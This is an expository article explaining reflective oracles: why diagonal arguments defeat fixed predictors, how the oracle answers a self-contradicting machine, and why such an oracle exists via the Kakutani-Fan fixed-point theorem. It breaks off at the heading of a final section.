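# Reflective oracles: fixed points for programs that consult a predictor of themselves

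## Why can a program not simply compute what its own predictor will say?

A reflective oracle is an idealized device that answers yes or no when asked whether a given computer program will output 1 with probability above a given p. The program may consult the oracle while it runs, even about its own output, which is why the oracle is called reflective. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced the device to fill a gap in the foundations of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Game theorists assume that players can work out what their opponents will do. If the players are programs, this assumption leads to contradictions that more computing power does not remove.

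### Machines, coins and oracles

The standard mathematical model of a program is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a tape divided into squares, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. The machine is always in one of finitely many states. Its state and the symbol being scanned fully determine what it writes, which way the head moves, and which state comes next.

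A Turing machine has unlimited tape and time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* entry notes that some functions it can compute may need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. A proof that no Turing machine can do something is therefore much stronger than a claim that computers are too slow to do it. Turing also showed that a machine's table of rules can be written as text on another machine's tape, and he constructed a universal machine that reads any other machine's table and reproduces its steps. The obvious way to predict what a program will do is therefore to run it.

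A probabilistic machine adds to the basic model an instruction that flips a coin with a stated chance of heads, say 1/2 or 3/7, and continues according to the result. Predicting such a machine means stating how likely each of its outputs is. An oracle machine instead adds the ability to ask an outside device, the oracle, a question and receive the answer in a single step. Turing introduced oracles in 1939 and declined to explain how they work, except to say that an oracle "cannot be a machine" (quoted in Calculemus' *Alan Turing*).

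How much an oracle adds depends on the questions it answers. Arbital's *Turing machine* contrasts an oracle that computes factorials, which any ordinary machine could do itself, with one that decides whether a given program ever halts, which no ordinary machine can do in general. Logicians use oracles to compare problems by asking which other questions a program could settle if it were given the answers to one.

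### A program that contains its own text

To ask a predictor about itself, a program must be able to refer to itself. The logician Stephen Kleene showed in 1938 that this is possible, even though a text cannot hold a full copy of itself and some further instructions without being longer than itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* entry gives the relevant form of his recursion theorem as a corollary: for every task F that takes a program's text and an input y, and that a machine can carry out, some program n performs F on its own text. On input y, n does exactly what F does on n and y.

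The construction takes three steps.

1. For any program x, let s(x) be the text of the program that results from fixing x's own text as x's first input. Producing s(x) is a matter of copying and pasting, so a machine can do it.
2. Write a program D that takes a text x and an input y, works out s(x), and then performs F on s(x) and y. Let d be the text of D.
3. Let n be s(d), that is, D with d fixed as its first input. On input y, this program works out s(d) and performs F on s(d) and y. But s(d) is n.

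The program n stores the text of D and a recipe for rebuilding all of n from that text, rather than a literal copy of itself. The simplest case is a quine, a program whose only output is its own source code. Fallenstein and colleagues point out that the same technique yields two programs that each have access to the other's source code.

Kleene's proof requires only that the model of computation have a numbering of its programs and a mechanical way to fix one of a program's inputs. Oracle machines meet both conditions, because "call the oracle" is just another instruction in the program's text. A machine can therefore query any oracle about itself.

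### The machine that does the opposite

Suppose a predictor P takes the text of any program that halts with output 0 or 1 and always returns that program's output. P is deterministic, so it always gives the same answer for the same text, and programs may call it.

By Kleene's theorem there is a program L that obtains its own text, calls P on it, and outputs the opposite:

L() = 1 − P(L)

L outputs 0 if P returns 1 and outputs 1 if P returns 0, so P always predicts L's output incorrectly. But L halts, because it only makes one call and one subtraction, so it is among the programs that P should predict correctly. Therefore, no such predictor exists. We will call L the liar machine, after the sentence "This sentence is false."

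Logicians call this a diagonal argument. Consider a table with a row for each program and a column for each text that a program might receive. The diagonal shows what each program does with its own text. A program that reversed every entry on the diagonal would differ from every row in at least one place. It would therefore differ from its own row, so no such program can exist.

The contradiction arises only if P always answers, each of its answers is fixed, and L can get the answer before it acts. P may still be right about very many programs, including every program that never calls P, and an observer whose answers never reach L can easily predict L.

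The argument does not assume that P is a program. If P were an oracle that answered in one step by unexplained means, L would also make its answer wrong. Asking about probabilities does not help either. If the question is whether L outputs 1 with probability above one half, a fixed answer of yes makes the true probability 0, and a fixed answer of no makes it 1. Because no fixed answer about L is correct, a better method of prediction would not help, and the difficulty of computing predictions is not the obstacle, or not the only one.

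Of the three conditions, simulation violates only the requirement that P always answers. If P works by running the program it receives, then it runs L when asked about L, L calls P on L, and P starts to run L again. This repeats forever, so P never returns any answer about L, right or wrong.

### Two programs that simulate each other

The same problem arises even when no program is designed to contradict its predictor. Fallenstein and colleagues illustrate this with the game of Matching Pennies, in which two players, A and B, each choose heads or tails. A wins a dollar if the choices match, and B wins if they differ. Both players are deterministic Turing machines with unlimited computing power, and each knows the complete initial state of the world, including the other's source code.

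Each machine then definitely plays heads or definitely plays tails. Suppose A plays heads. B predicts this and plays tails. But A predicts B's choice and plays tails as well, which contradicts the supposition. Supposing that A plays tails leads to a contradiction too. For any pair of choices, one of the players would have predicted the other's choice and played differently.

In practice, the two programs would loop forever before reaching a contradiction. A runs B's code to see what B will do, but B's code begins by running A's code, which begins by running B's code, so neither program ever makes a move. The loop does not depend on the players' conflicting interests. If both players won a dollar for matching, "both play heads" would be a consistent outcome, but two programs that tried to reach it by simulating each other would still loop forever. A program could break the loop by capping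 the number of steps it spends on simulation, but when it reaches the cap it has to move by some default rule instead of a prediction.

The economist Ken Binmore had seen the problem almost thirty years earlier. In *Modeling Rational Players* (1987), he imagined a game that opens with the players exchanging their Gödel numbers, which encode their programs. A perfectly rational machine should then be able to predict its opponents, since it has every detail of their design. A universal Turing machine can do so, but Binmore wrote that no machine can predict its opponents without error and "simultaneously participate in the action of the game". He therefore called perfect rationality an unattainable ideal.

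Anderlini (1990), in *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games*, turned Binmore's informal remark into theorems about games between Turing machines that receive all the relevant information as input. In these games, no Turing machine always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice. This holds even when all the machines are economic optimizers, so it is hard to blame the difficulty on perverse opponents like the liar machine.

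### Why a halting oracle does not help

One possible remedy for computations that never end is to give the players an oracle that detects them. Turing's halting problem asks whether a given program will halt on a given input, and no Turing machine solves it for every program. The proof uses the same argument as the liar machine. Suppose some program H decided the question. Then one could write a program G that takes a text x and uses H to find out whether program x halts when it receives its own text. G loops forever if H answers yes and stops if H answers no. Given its own text, G therefore halts exactly when H answers that it does not, so H is wrong about G.

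A halting oracle is defined to report correctly whether any ordinary program halts. A machine with such an oracle can predict any ordinary deterministic program. It queries the oracle, then runs the program to get its output if the program halts, and predicts no output if it doesn't.

But in a game between equals, the opponent has the oracle too. Its code calls the oracle, and the halting oracle covers only programs that make no such calls. As Fallenstein and colleagues note, a machine with a halting oracle can predict an ordinary Turing machine, but it cannot in general predict another oracle machine. Direct simulation doesn't help either. A could run B's code and pass B's questions on to the oracle, but B is running A's code in the same way, so the infinite regress returns.

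A stronger oracle could decide which machines equipped with a halting oracle will halt, but it could not decide this for machines that consult the stronger oracle itself. Those would require a still stronger oracle, and so on without end. Each oracle avoids the liar machine only because it cannot be asked about machines that use it. An oracle at a higher level can therefore predict programs at lower levels, which is enough for a predictor that only observes. But two players with the same powers are at the same level, so neither can predict the other this way.

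### How game theory gets out, and at what price

Game theorists have their own answer to Matching Pennies, and it uses three notions that recur throughout the theory of reflective oracles.

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's possible actions. For example, a player choosing between heads and tails sets the probability of heads, and the action is then selected at random. A pure strategy always selects the same action.

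A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player and possibly mixed, in which no player gains by changing only their own. In Matching Pennies, suppose B plays heads with probability q. A then wins with probability q by playing heads and 1 − q by playing tails. Unless q is exactly 1/2, one of these is strictly better, so A will always choose it, and B then does best by always choosing the opposite. The same reasoning applies to A's odds, so the only equilibrium is for both to play heads with probability 1/2.

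A fixed point of a map is an input that the map sends to itself or, if the map returns a set of outputs, an input that belongs to the set the map returns for it. For example, a Nash equilibrium is a fixed point of the map that takes the players' strategies to the set of all best replies to them. For the liar machine, the map from P's answer to L's output swaps 0 and 1, so it has no fixed point. If numbers between 0 and 1 are also allowed, the map from x to 1 − x has a fixed point at 1/2.

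So randomization gives the players a consistent way to predict one another, but it does not explain how a program could work out the right odds. A programmer can write a machine that flips a coin and plays heads half the time. But for machine A to reason its way to those odds, it would need to know B's probability of playing heads, which depends on B's view of A's probability, which depends on A's view of B's. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, describe this recursion of beliefs as the source of a long-standing problem about players who learn, with many impossibility results.

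Classical game theory avoids the recursion by having a theorist outside the game list the players, their actions and their payoffs, and then look for an equilibrium. No player has to compute it. Fallenstein and colleagues object that this treats players as special objects, when in the real world they are physical things like any other. If the laws of physics are computable, a player's decision process is one more computation inside the world, and a complete theory should let an agent reason about its opponents the same way it reasons about the weather, without anyone first labeling them as players.

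Such an agent would need a predictor that covers the whole world, including the agent and its opponents, but the liar machine rules out every predictor whose answers are fixed. Fallenstein and colleagues instead let their oracle answer some questions at random. They proved that agents who use this oracle to choose their actions play a Nash equilibrium whose probabilities come from the oracle.

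## What exactly is a reflective oracle, and how does it answer a machine built to contradict it?

Fallenstein and colleagues let their oracle answer at random only when a program's probability of outputting 1 exactly equals the number in the question. For any program that always halts, this happens at a single number, and the oracle answers every other question about that program correctly and without randomness. This exception is enough to handle the liar machine.

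### The definition

Let M be a probabilistic oracle machine, which can flip coins with rational odds and consult an oracle O. A query (M, p) is the question of whether M outputs 1 with probability above p, where p is a rational number from 0 to 1. The oracle returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. For now, M must halt with probability 1 and output either 0 or 1.

Write P(M = 1) for the probability that M outputs 1 when O answers M's own questions. The oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions for every query:

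- If P(M = 1) > p, then O(M, p) returns 1 with probability 1.
- If P(M = 1) < p, then O(M, p) returns 0 with probability 1.

If P(M = 1) = p, neither condition applies, and the oracle may return 1 with any probability from 0 to 1.

Suppose M flips a coin that lands heads with probability 3/7 and outputs 1 on heads. A reflective oracle returns 1 for the query (M, 0.4) and 0 for (M, 0.5), because 3/7 is about 0.43. It may return anything for (M, 3/7).

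This M never consults the oracle, so its probability is fixed in advance. For a machine that does consult the oracle, P(M = 1) depends on the answers it receives, and those answers must also be correct about P(M = 1). The two conditions therefore define what counts as a correct set of answers for all machines at once, but they don't provide a way to find one. Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point argument to prove that at least one such set exists.

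Because of the exception at equality, an answer of 1 means only that M's probability is at least p, and an answer of 0 means only that it is at most p. Every answer is true in this sense, including the random ones.

Fallenstein and colleagues also assume that separate calls to the oracle are independent, even when they concern the same query. The probability of returning 1 on each query then fully describes the oracle's behavior. Independence matters in games such as Matching Pennies. Suppose player A makes one call to the oracle and plays whatever it returns. If the oracle gave the same answer each time, B could copy A's call, learn A's move and play the opposite. With independent calls, B gets a fresh random answer and learns nothing from it about how A's call came out.

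### Where the idea came from

The first version came from mathematical logic. In a research forum post titled *Topological truth predicates*, Benya Fallenstein (2014) described a function that takes two sentences that cannot both be true. It returns 0 if one is true, 1 if the other is true, and an arbitrary number between 0 and 1 if neither is. An agent could apply it to the sentences "action a is better" and "action b is better" and use the result as its probability of choosing b, so it might randomize when the actions are equally good. Fallenstein took the idea from mixed strategies in game theory and from Christiano's earlier work on probabilities for self-referring sentences. The construction relied on set theory with an axiom beyond the standard ones.

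Christiano commented below the post that few readers could follow it in that form, and proposed using Turing machines with an oracle instead. He had discussed such an oracle with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in March 2013 and worked out the details with Taylor that April. His oracle estimated a machine's output probability to whatever precision the caller requested. Fallenstein's next version replaced the estimate with a yes-or-no question about a threshold p.

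That version still had an awkward rule for programs that might run forever. Taylor, writing as jessicata, recounts in *Forum Digest* (2015) that the oracle returned 0 for any program that did not halt with every possible oracle. Fallenstein's *Multibit reflective oracles* (2015) dropped this rule and also let callers ask how a long string of output begins. Another post, *Single bit reflective oracles are enough*, showed that these longer questions were unnecessary because a caller can ask about one bit at a time, given the bits before it.

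### What the oracle says to the liar machine

With this oracle, the liar machine takes the form

M = 1 − O(M, 1/2)

Let x be the probability that the oracle returns 1 to the query (M, 1/2). M outputs 1 exactly when the oracle returns 0, so P(M = 1) = 1 − x. There are three cases.

- If x is below 1/2, then P(M = 1) is above 1/2, so the oracle must always return 1. That would make x equal to 1, which is a contradiction.
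- If x is above 1/2, then P(M = 1) is below 1/2, so the oracle must always return 0. That would make x equal to 0, again a contradiction.
- If x is exactly 1/2, then P(M = 1) is also 1/2. The oracle is free to return 1 with any probability, including 1/2, so there is no contradiction.

The oracle must therefore return 1 with probability 1/2. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) that every reflective oracle does this, however much they differ on other queries.

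M still outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer, but this no longer makes the oracle wrong, because the answer describes M's output probabilities rather than its output on a particular run. An answer of 1 means that M outputs 1 with probability at least one half, which is true even on runs where M then outputs 0. Anyone who sees the answer before M acts can still work out what M will output.

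One might think that the oracle responds to any paradox by tossing a fair coin. Changing the threshold shows that it doesn't. Take

M = 1 − O(M, 0.3)

Again let x be the probability that the oracle returns 1, so that P(M = 1) = 1 − x. If x is below 0.7, M outputs 1 with probability above 0.3, so the oracle must always return 1, making x = 1. If x is above 0.7, M outputs 1 with probability below 0.3, so the oracle must always return 0, making x = 0. Both cases are contradictions, so x must be exactly 0.7. M then outputs 1 with probability 0.3, the threshold in its query.

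The same reasoning works for any threshold p. The oracle returns 1 with probability 1 − p, and M outputs 1 with probability p. The programmer can set how often M outputs 1 by choosing p, but cannot make the oracle wrong. Other machines can also get definite answers about M. When p is 0.3, the oracle always returns 1 to the query (M, 0.2) and 0 to (M, 0.5).

When the threshold is 0, the oracle does not randomize its answer to the contradicting machine. This machine, M = 1 − O(M, 0), queries the oracle about whether M has any chance of outputting 1, then outputs the opposite of the answer. The oracle always returns 1, so M always outputs 0. The oracle's "yes" is literally false, but the definition permits it because M's probability of outputting 1 exactly equals the threshold, and at equality the oracle may give either answer.

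Suppose M instead calls O(M, 1/2) twice and outputs 1 only if both calls return 0. Because the calls are independent, P(M = 1) is (1 − x)². By the same argument as before, this must equal 1/2, so x is 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.293. The oracle's answer probability is irrational even though the machine's program contains only rational numbers. If the oracle repeated its first answer on the second call, x would be 1/2.

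| How M works | P(M = 1), in terms of x | The only consistent x | Resulting P(M = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs 1 − O(M, 1/2) | 1 − x | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Outputs 1 − O(M, 0.3) | 1 − x | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Outputs 1 − O(M, 0) | 1 − x | 1 | 0 |
| Outputs 1 if two calls to O(M, 1/2) both return 0 | (1 − x)² | about 0.293 | 1/2 |

Each of these machines has only one consistent x, but other machines have several, such as one that outputs whatever the oracle returns about it.

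*Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) considers an oracle that must correctly report the output of any program that halts, but may return either 0 or 1 for a program that runs forever. This freedom does not help with the liar machine, because that machine always halts.

### Finding a probability one question at a time

A single answer indicates only whether a probability is above or below p. To find the probability, a machine can run a binary search, halving the range of possible values with each question.

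A machine can estimate r, the probability that M outputs 1, by binary search. It starts with the range from 0 to 1 and queries (M, 1/2). If the oracle returns 1, r is at least 1/2 and the machine keeps the upper half of the range. If the oracle returns 0, the machine keeps the lower half. It then repeats the process with the midpoint of the remaining range. After ten calls, the range is less than 0.001 wide.

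Take the machine 1 − O(M, 0.3), for which r is 0.3. A search by some other machine goes like this:

1. At 1/2 the oracle returns 0, which leaves 0 to 0.5.
2. At 0.25 it returns 1, which leaves 0.25 to 0.5.
3. At 0.375 it returns 0, which leaves 0.25 to 0.375.
4. At 0.3125 it returns 0, which leaves 0.25 to 0.3125.

Repeatedly halving the range from 0 to 1 never produces 0.3 as a midpoint, so the search never queries 0.3. The oracle's answers to the search are therefore all certain, even though its answer to M's own question is random.

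An answer can be random only if a midpoint equals r. If r is 1/2, as it is for the original liar machine, the first answer is random. If that answer is 1, the search keeps the range from 1/2 to 1, and every later answer is 0, so the range shrinks toward 1/2 from above. If it is 0, every later answer is 1, and the range shrinks toward 1/2 from below. No midpoint comes up twice, so a search gets at most one random answer. Wyeth and colleagues write in their proof that the process may behave randomly "but the limit is always correct".

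The reason is clearer when the answers are written in a row, because they are the binary digits of r. When r is 0.3, the answers begin 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, and 0.3 in binary begins 0.01001. A number such as 1/2 has two binary expansions, 0.1000… and 0.0111…, just as 1 can be written as 0.999… in decimal. The random answer only determines which of the two expansions the search produces.

A caller can use the search to estimate r as closely as it likes, but it can never confirm that r is exactly some given number, because the range still has some width after any finite number of calls. Wyeth and colleagues identify this limit as the reason the diagonal argument fails. A machine that could determine its own output probability exactly could act on the result and make it false.

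Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor turn the search into a way of imitating M without running it. The imitating machine queries the oracle at the current midpoint and flips a fair coin. On heads, it outputs the oracle's answer and stops. On tails, it uses the answer to halve the range and repeats. It stops in round k with probability 1/2^k, and its output is then the k-th binary digit of r. Summed over all rounds, its probability of outputting 1 is exactly r, the same as M's. It makes two oracle calls on average. It avoids the infinite regress of programs that simulate each other because it uses M's text only in its questions to the oracle.

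### Machines that may never halt

So far M has had to halt with probability 1. A caller often can't check whether it does, but the definition can't simply drop the requirement. The problem arises with a machine M that calls O(M, 1/2) repeatedly and tallies the answers. M stops and outputs 1 only when the tally gives strong evidence that x, the probability that the oracle returns 1, is below 1/2. Otherwise it runs forever. Statisticians can design this test so that it is certain to stop if x is below 1/2, and stops with probability at most 1/10 otherwise.

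Under the original conditions, no x would be consistent for this machine. If x is below 1/2, M outputs 1 with certainty, so the oracle must always return 1. If x is 1/2 or more, M outputs 1 with probability at most 1/10, so the oracle must always return 0. P(M = 1) jumps from one side of the threshold to the other without equaling it, so the oracle never has the freedom that equality would allow.

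Fallenstein and colleagues solve this by changing when the oracle must return 0:

- If P(M = 1) > p, then O(M, p) returns 1 with probability 1.
- If P(M = 0) > 1 − p, then O(M, p) returns 0 with probability 1.

If M always halts with output 0 or 1, then P(M = 0) is 1 − P(M = 1), and these are the original conditions. If M may run forever, the oracle has to return 0 only if M outputs 0 often enough, not merely because M rarely outputs 1. The tallying machine never outputs 0, so an oracle that always returns 1 to its question is now consistent, even though the machine then almost always runs forever.

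Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.2, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and runs forever with probability 0.3. The oracle must return 1 for every p below 0.2 and 0 for every p above 0.5. Between those values it may return either. If the machine always halted, its probability of outputting 1 could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5, depending on how the remaining 0.3 was divided between the two outputs.

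Dividing this missing probability between the outputs is called completion. The oracle in Fallenstein and colleagues' existence proof has a cutoff q for each machine. It returns 1 for p below q and 0 for p above q, as if the machine output 1 with probability q and 0 with probability 1 − q. In the example, a cutoff of 0.2 assigns all the missing probability to output 0, a cutoff of 0.5 assigns it all to output 1, and a cutoff of 0.35 splits it evenly.

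In the extreme case, a machine immediately loops forever without outputting anything. P(M = 1) and P(M = 0) are both 0, so neither condition ever applies, and the cutoff can be any number from 0 to 1. One reflective oracle may treat the loop as a machine that always outputs 1, and another may treat it as a fair coin. A binary search finds the cutoff in either case, so the caller cannot tell from the result whether M is a real coin-flipping program or an endless loop that the oracle treats as one.

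Completion also ensures that the imitating machine halts with probability 1, even if the original does not, and that it produces each output at least as often as the original. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor use this to replace every program that might run forever with one that does not. In their version, M also takes an input x, such as the bits it has received so far, and the query becomes (M, x, p).

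Later papers differ in how much freedom they give the oracle in the gap. Leike and colleagues require only the two conditions above, so their oracle may randomize at every p in the gap and need not have a single cutoff. A binary search can then end at a different number each time. If the oracle tossed a fair coin at every p for an endless loop, each binary digit would be random, so the search could end anywhere between 0 and 1. They therefore define the completed probability as the search's average endpoint, which is 1/2 in this case.

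Wyeth and colleagues require a cutoff and call such an oracle a "step reflective oracle". They attribute this stricter definition to the 2015 paper, although the conditions stated there are the same as Leike's and the cutoff appears only in the proof. They need the cutoff for machines with more than two possible output symbols. For these machines, the query also names a symbol, each symbol has its own cutoff, and the cutoffs must add up to 1. With two symbols, a search for the probability of one gives the other by subtraction, but with three, separate searches under the looser conditions could end at numbers that do not add up to 1.

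## Why must such an oracle exist?

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some set of answers meets the definition for every machine at once. They treat the answers as a list of unknown numbers, define a rule that corrects any guess at the list, and use a fixed-point theorem to show that some guess needs no correction.

### Two tables and a rule for updating them

The unknowns fill two tables, query and eval. query(M, p) is the probability that the oracle returns 1 on the query (M, p), and eval(M) stands for the probability that M outputs 1. Every entry lies between 0 and 1. There are infinitely many entries, but we can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, because every program is a finite text and every threshold is a rational number.

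Fallenstein and colleagues count the contents of a machine's tapes as part of the machine, so after M runs for one step it is a different machine, with its own entry in eval. This lets them describe a computation of any length by relating each machine to the one it becomes after one step.

The update rule takes a pair of tables and gives all the new pairs that count as acceptable corrections. For query, it compares the old eval entry with the threshold:

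- If eval(M) > p, the new query(M, p) is 1.
- If eval(M) < p, the new query(M, p) is 0.
- If eval(M) = p, the new query(M, p) may be any number from 0 to 1.

For eval, the new entry depends on what M does in its first step:

- If M takes an ordinary step and becomes N, the new eval(M) is the old eval(N).
- If M flips a coin and becomes N with probability r and N′ otherwise, the new eval(M) is r · eval(N) + (1 − r) · eval(N′).
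- If M puts the query (K, p) to the oracle, becoming N on the answer 0 and N′ on the answer 1, the new eval(M) is (1 − q) · eval(N) + q · eval(N′), where q is the old query(K, p).
- If M halts, the new eval(M) is 1 for output 1, 0 for output 0, and any number from 0 to 1 for any other output.

A pair of tables can have many acceptable corrections, because some entries may take any value. A fixed point is a pair that is one of its own acceptable corrections.

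Query alone is enough for machines that halt whatever the oracle answers. The oracle's answer probabilities determine each such machine's true probability of outputting 1, which can be compared directly with the thresholds. But if a machine may run forever, its true probability can jump as the answer probabilities change, as it does for the machine that tallies the oracle's answers about itself. The one-step rules avoid such jumps because each new eval entry comes from adding and multiplying at most three old entries.

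### Checking the conditions of the theorem

Shizuo Kakutani proved a fixed-point theorem for set-valued maps in 1941, and Ky Fan extended it to infinitely many dimensions in 1952. Benya Fallenstein gives the version that the proof needs:

Let A be a non-empty, convex and compact subset of a locally convex topological vector space. Let f assign to each point x of A a non-empty, convex and compact subset f(x) of A. If the graph of f is closed, then some x in A belongs to f(x).

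Here A is the set of all pairs of tables with entries between 0 and 1, and f is the update. "Locally convex" is a technical requirement on the surrounding space, which the space of infinite lists of real numbers meets if convergence of a sequence of lists means that each entry converges separately.

A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Mixing two tables in any proportion gives another table with entries between 0 and 1, so A is convex.

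Here, compactness means that every sequence in A has a subsequence that converges to a point in A. This is a standard fact for sequences of numbers between 0 and 1. For a sequence of pairs of tables, we can choose a subsequence along which entry 1 converges, then choose a subsequence of that one along which entry 2 also converges, and continue through all the entries. Taking the first term of the first subsequence, the second term of the second, and so on gives a single subsequence along which every entry converges. Tychonoff's theorem covers the general case.

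The sets f(x) are non-empty because the rules constrain each new entry separately, using only the old tables, so they cannot conflict. The sets are convex and compact because each rule permits either a single number or the whole range from 0 to 1. The oracle must be able to answer randomly at equality, because otherwise the only permitted values there would be 0 and 1, and f(x) would not be convex.

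The graph of f is the set of all pairs (x, y) in which y is an acceptable correction of x. It is closed if y is an acceptable correction of x whenever a sequence of old tables converges to x and acceptable corrections of those tables converge to y.

The one-step rules pass this test because sums and products carry over to limits. For the threshold rules, suppose eval(M) is above p in the limit. Then it is above p from some point in the sequence onward, so the new query(M, p) is 1 from then on, and its limit is 1, as the rule requires. The same argument works below p. If eval(M) equals p in the limit, any value of query(M, p) is acceptable.

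These requirements also explain why the definition lets the oracle take any value from 0 to 1 when eval(M) = p. As eval(M) approaches p from above, the new query entry stays at 1, so for the graph to be closed, 1 must be allowed when eval(M) equals p. By the same argument from below, 0 must be allowed too, and convexity then requires every value in between.

In a comment on Benya Fallenstein's post about multibit oracles, Cole Wyeth pointed out that using the closed-graph condition in this way requires a metrizable space, meaning one where convergence can be defined by a distance. The space of tables is metrizable because the tables' entries can be numbered. All the hypotheses are therefore satisfied, so some pair of tables is a fixed point.

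### From a fixed point to a reflective oracle

Let an oracle answer with the probabilities in a fixed point's query table. The threshold rules make its answers correct about eval. But eval must also be correct about the machines, and the one-step rules only make each entry agree with the next one. For a machine that loops back to its own starting state, the rule is eval(M) = eval(M), which any number satisfies.

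Fallenstein and colleagues close this gap by induction on running time. The claim for T steps is that every machine M satisfies

P(M outputs 1 within T steps) ≤ eval(M) ≤ 1 − P(M outputs 0 within T steps)

For T = 0 no machine has output anything yet, so the claim is only that eval(M) lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the claim holds for T steps, and let M begin by calling the oracle, which returns 1 with probability q. M then becomes N with probability 1 − q and N′ with probability q, and has T steps left. Its probability of outputting 1 within T + 1 steps is therefore

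(1 − q) · P(N outputs 1 within T steps) + q · P(N′ outputs 1 within T steps)

By the claim for T steps, this is at most (1 − q) · eval(N) + q · eval(N′), which equals eval(M) at a fixed point. The upper bound and the other kinds of first step work the same way. The argument requires oracle calls to be independent. Otherwise, the answer M has already received could change the odds of later answers, and N would not behave like a machine starting from scratch.

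As T grows without limit, the claim becomes

P(M = 1) ≤ eval(M) ≤ 1 − P(M = 0)

If M always halts with output 0 or 1, the two ends of the interval, P(M = 1) and 1 − P(M = 0), are equal, and eval(M) is exactly P(M = 1). If M may run forever, eval(M) lies somewhere between the two ends, and this cutoff divides the probability of running forever between outputs 0 and 1. Both defining conditions follow. If P(M = 1) is above p, then eval(M) is above p and the oracle returns 1. If P(M = 0) is above 1 − p, then eval(M) is below p and the oracle returns 0.

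The same proof shows, more generally, that we can choose the oracle's answers to any set of queries in advance, and some oracle will give those answers and be reflective on all other queries. The only change is that the update leaves the entries for the chosen queries constant. For example, suppose we require the oracle to return 1 whenever the liar machine asks about itself. The machine then always outputs 0, so that answer is wrong, but the oracle still correctly returns 0 when asked whether the machine outputs 1 with probability above 0.2.

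### The liar machine in the unit square

For the liar machine L, which outputs 1 − O(L, 1/2), only the entries x = query(L, 1/2) and y = eval(L) matter. Assume L calls the oracle in its first step and then halts with the opposite answer. The one-step rule sets the new y to 1 − x. The threshold rule sets the new x to 1 if y is above 1/2 and to 0 if y is below 1/2, and allows any value if y is exactly 1/2.

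Each pair (x, y) is a point in the unit square, with x measured across and y measured up. The points that satisfy the one-step rule form the diagonal from the top left corner to the bottom right. The points that satisfy the threshold rule form a path that goes up the left edge to height 1/2, straight across the square, and up the right edge to the top. The diagonal and the path meet only at the center, (1/2, 1/2). Without the horizontal part of the path, where the oracle randomizes, they would not meet.

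We could try to find this point by starting with a guess and updating it repeatedly. Suppose we first guess that the oracle always returns 0 and L always outputs 1.

| Updates so far | query(L, 1/2) | eval(L) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |

After four updates, the guess has passed through every corner of the square and returned to where it started. If neither starting number is exactly 1/2, the guess reaches a corner within two updates and then repeats this same cycle forever.

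The average of the four corners is the fixed point here, (1/2, 1/2), but averaging over the cycle doesn't work in general. A machine that outputs 1 − O(M, 0.3) sends the guess around the same four corners in the same order, and its fixed point is (0.7, 0.3). The cycle contains no information about the threshold, so the right odds can't be calculated from the cycle alone.

Kakutani's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but gives no method for finding one, so the proof doesn't either. For suitable finite sets of queries, Fallenstein and colleagues give a more elementary proof that includes a method for finding the answers. For all queries at once, a program can at best approximate an oracle, without knowing how close it has come. The strategies in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* (2025) are "limit-computable" in this sense.

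### Why a simpler fixed-point theorem falls short

L. E. J. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem is older and better known than Kakutani's, but it does not apply here because the threshold rules do not define a continuous map. The new query(M, p) jumps from 0 to 1 as eval(M) rises past p. By Brouwer's theorem, every continuous map with a single output from a closed ball to itself has a fixed point. Mathematicians have extended the theorem to infinite-dimensional sets like the set of tables, but the extensions also require continuity.

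Fixing one choice for cases of equality would not remove the jump, and no single choice would suit every machine. The machine 1 − O(M, 1/2) is consistent only if the oracle returns 1 with probability 1/2 at equality, while 1 − O(M, 0.3) requires a probability of 0.7.

One could replace the jump with a steep ramp, so that the oracle's probability of returning 1 rises steadily from 0 to 1 as eval(M) goes from 0.05 below the threshold to 0.05 above it. The update is then continuous and Brouwer's theorem applies. For the machine 1 − O(M, 0.3), the fixed point has the oracle returning 1 with probability about 0.682 and M outputting 1 with probability about 0.318, instead of 0.7 and 0.3. But the oracle's answers are now unreliable whenever a machine's probability is within 0.05 of the threshold. Brouwer's theorem can still be used indirectly to get an exact reflective oracle, by making the ramp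 ever steeper and taking a limit, which works by the closed-graph argument above.

Another way to get continuity is to remove the threshold from the oracle's query. In the forum discussions that produced the early definitions, participants considered an oracle that takes only a machine M and returns a random sample of M's output. If M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, this oracle returns 1 with probability 0.3. The proof then needs only the eval table. When a machine consults the oracle about K, the rule for its new entry uses eval(K) in place of a query entry, so every rule consists of sums and products and the update is continuous. For machines that halt with other outputs, one picks a value. Brouwer's theorem is then enough to prove that a fixed point exists. A liar machine that outputs the opposite of its own sample gets the rule y = 1 − y, so y must be 1/2.

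But samples are a poor guide to which of two actions is better. Suppose a machine E outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 if action 1 is better, and below 1/2 if action 0 is better. With threshold questions, an agent can query the oracle with (E, 1/2) and take whichever action it returns. If E's probability is 0.51, the oracle always returns 1, while a single sample would favor action 1 only 51 percent of the time. A majority vote over 10,000 samples would be right about 98 percent of the time, but if E's probability were 0.5001, the same reliability would take about 100 million samples. Since E's probability can be arbitrarily close to 1/2, no fixed number of samples is enough for every case.

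Agents that sample can therefore approximate the best choice but cannot determine it exactly. An agent with a threshold oracle can do anything a sampling agent can, because it can sample any machine's output by using binary search to imitate the machine.

### The same technique applied to truth

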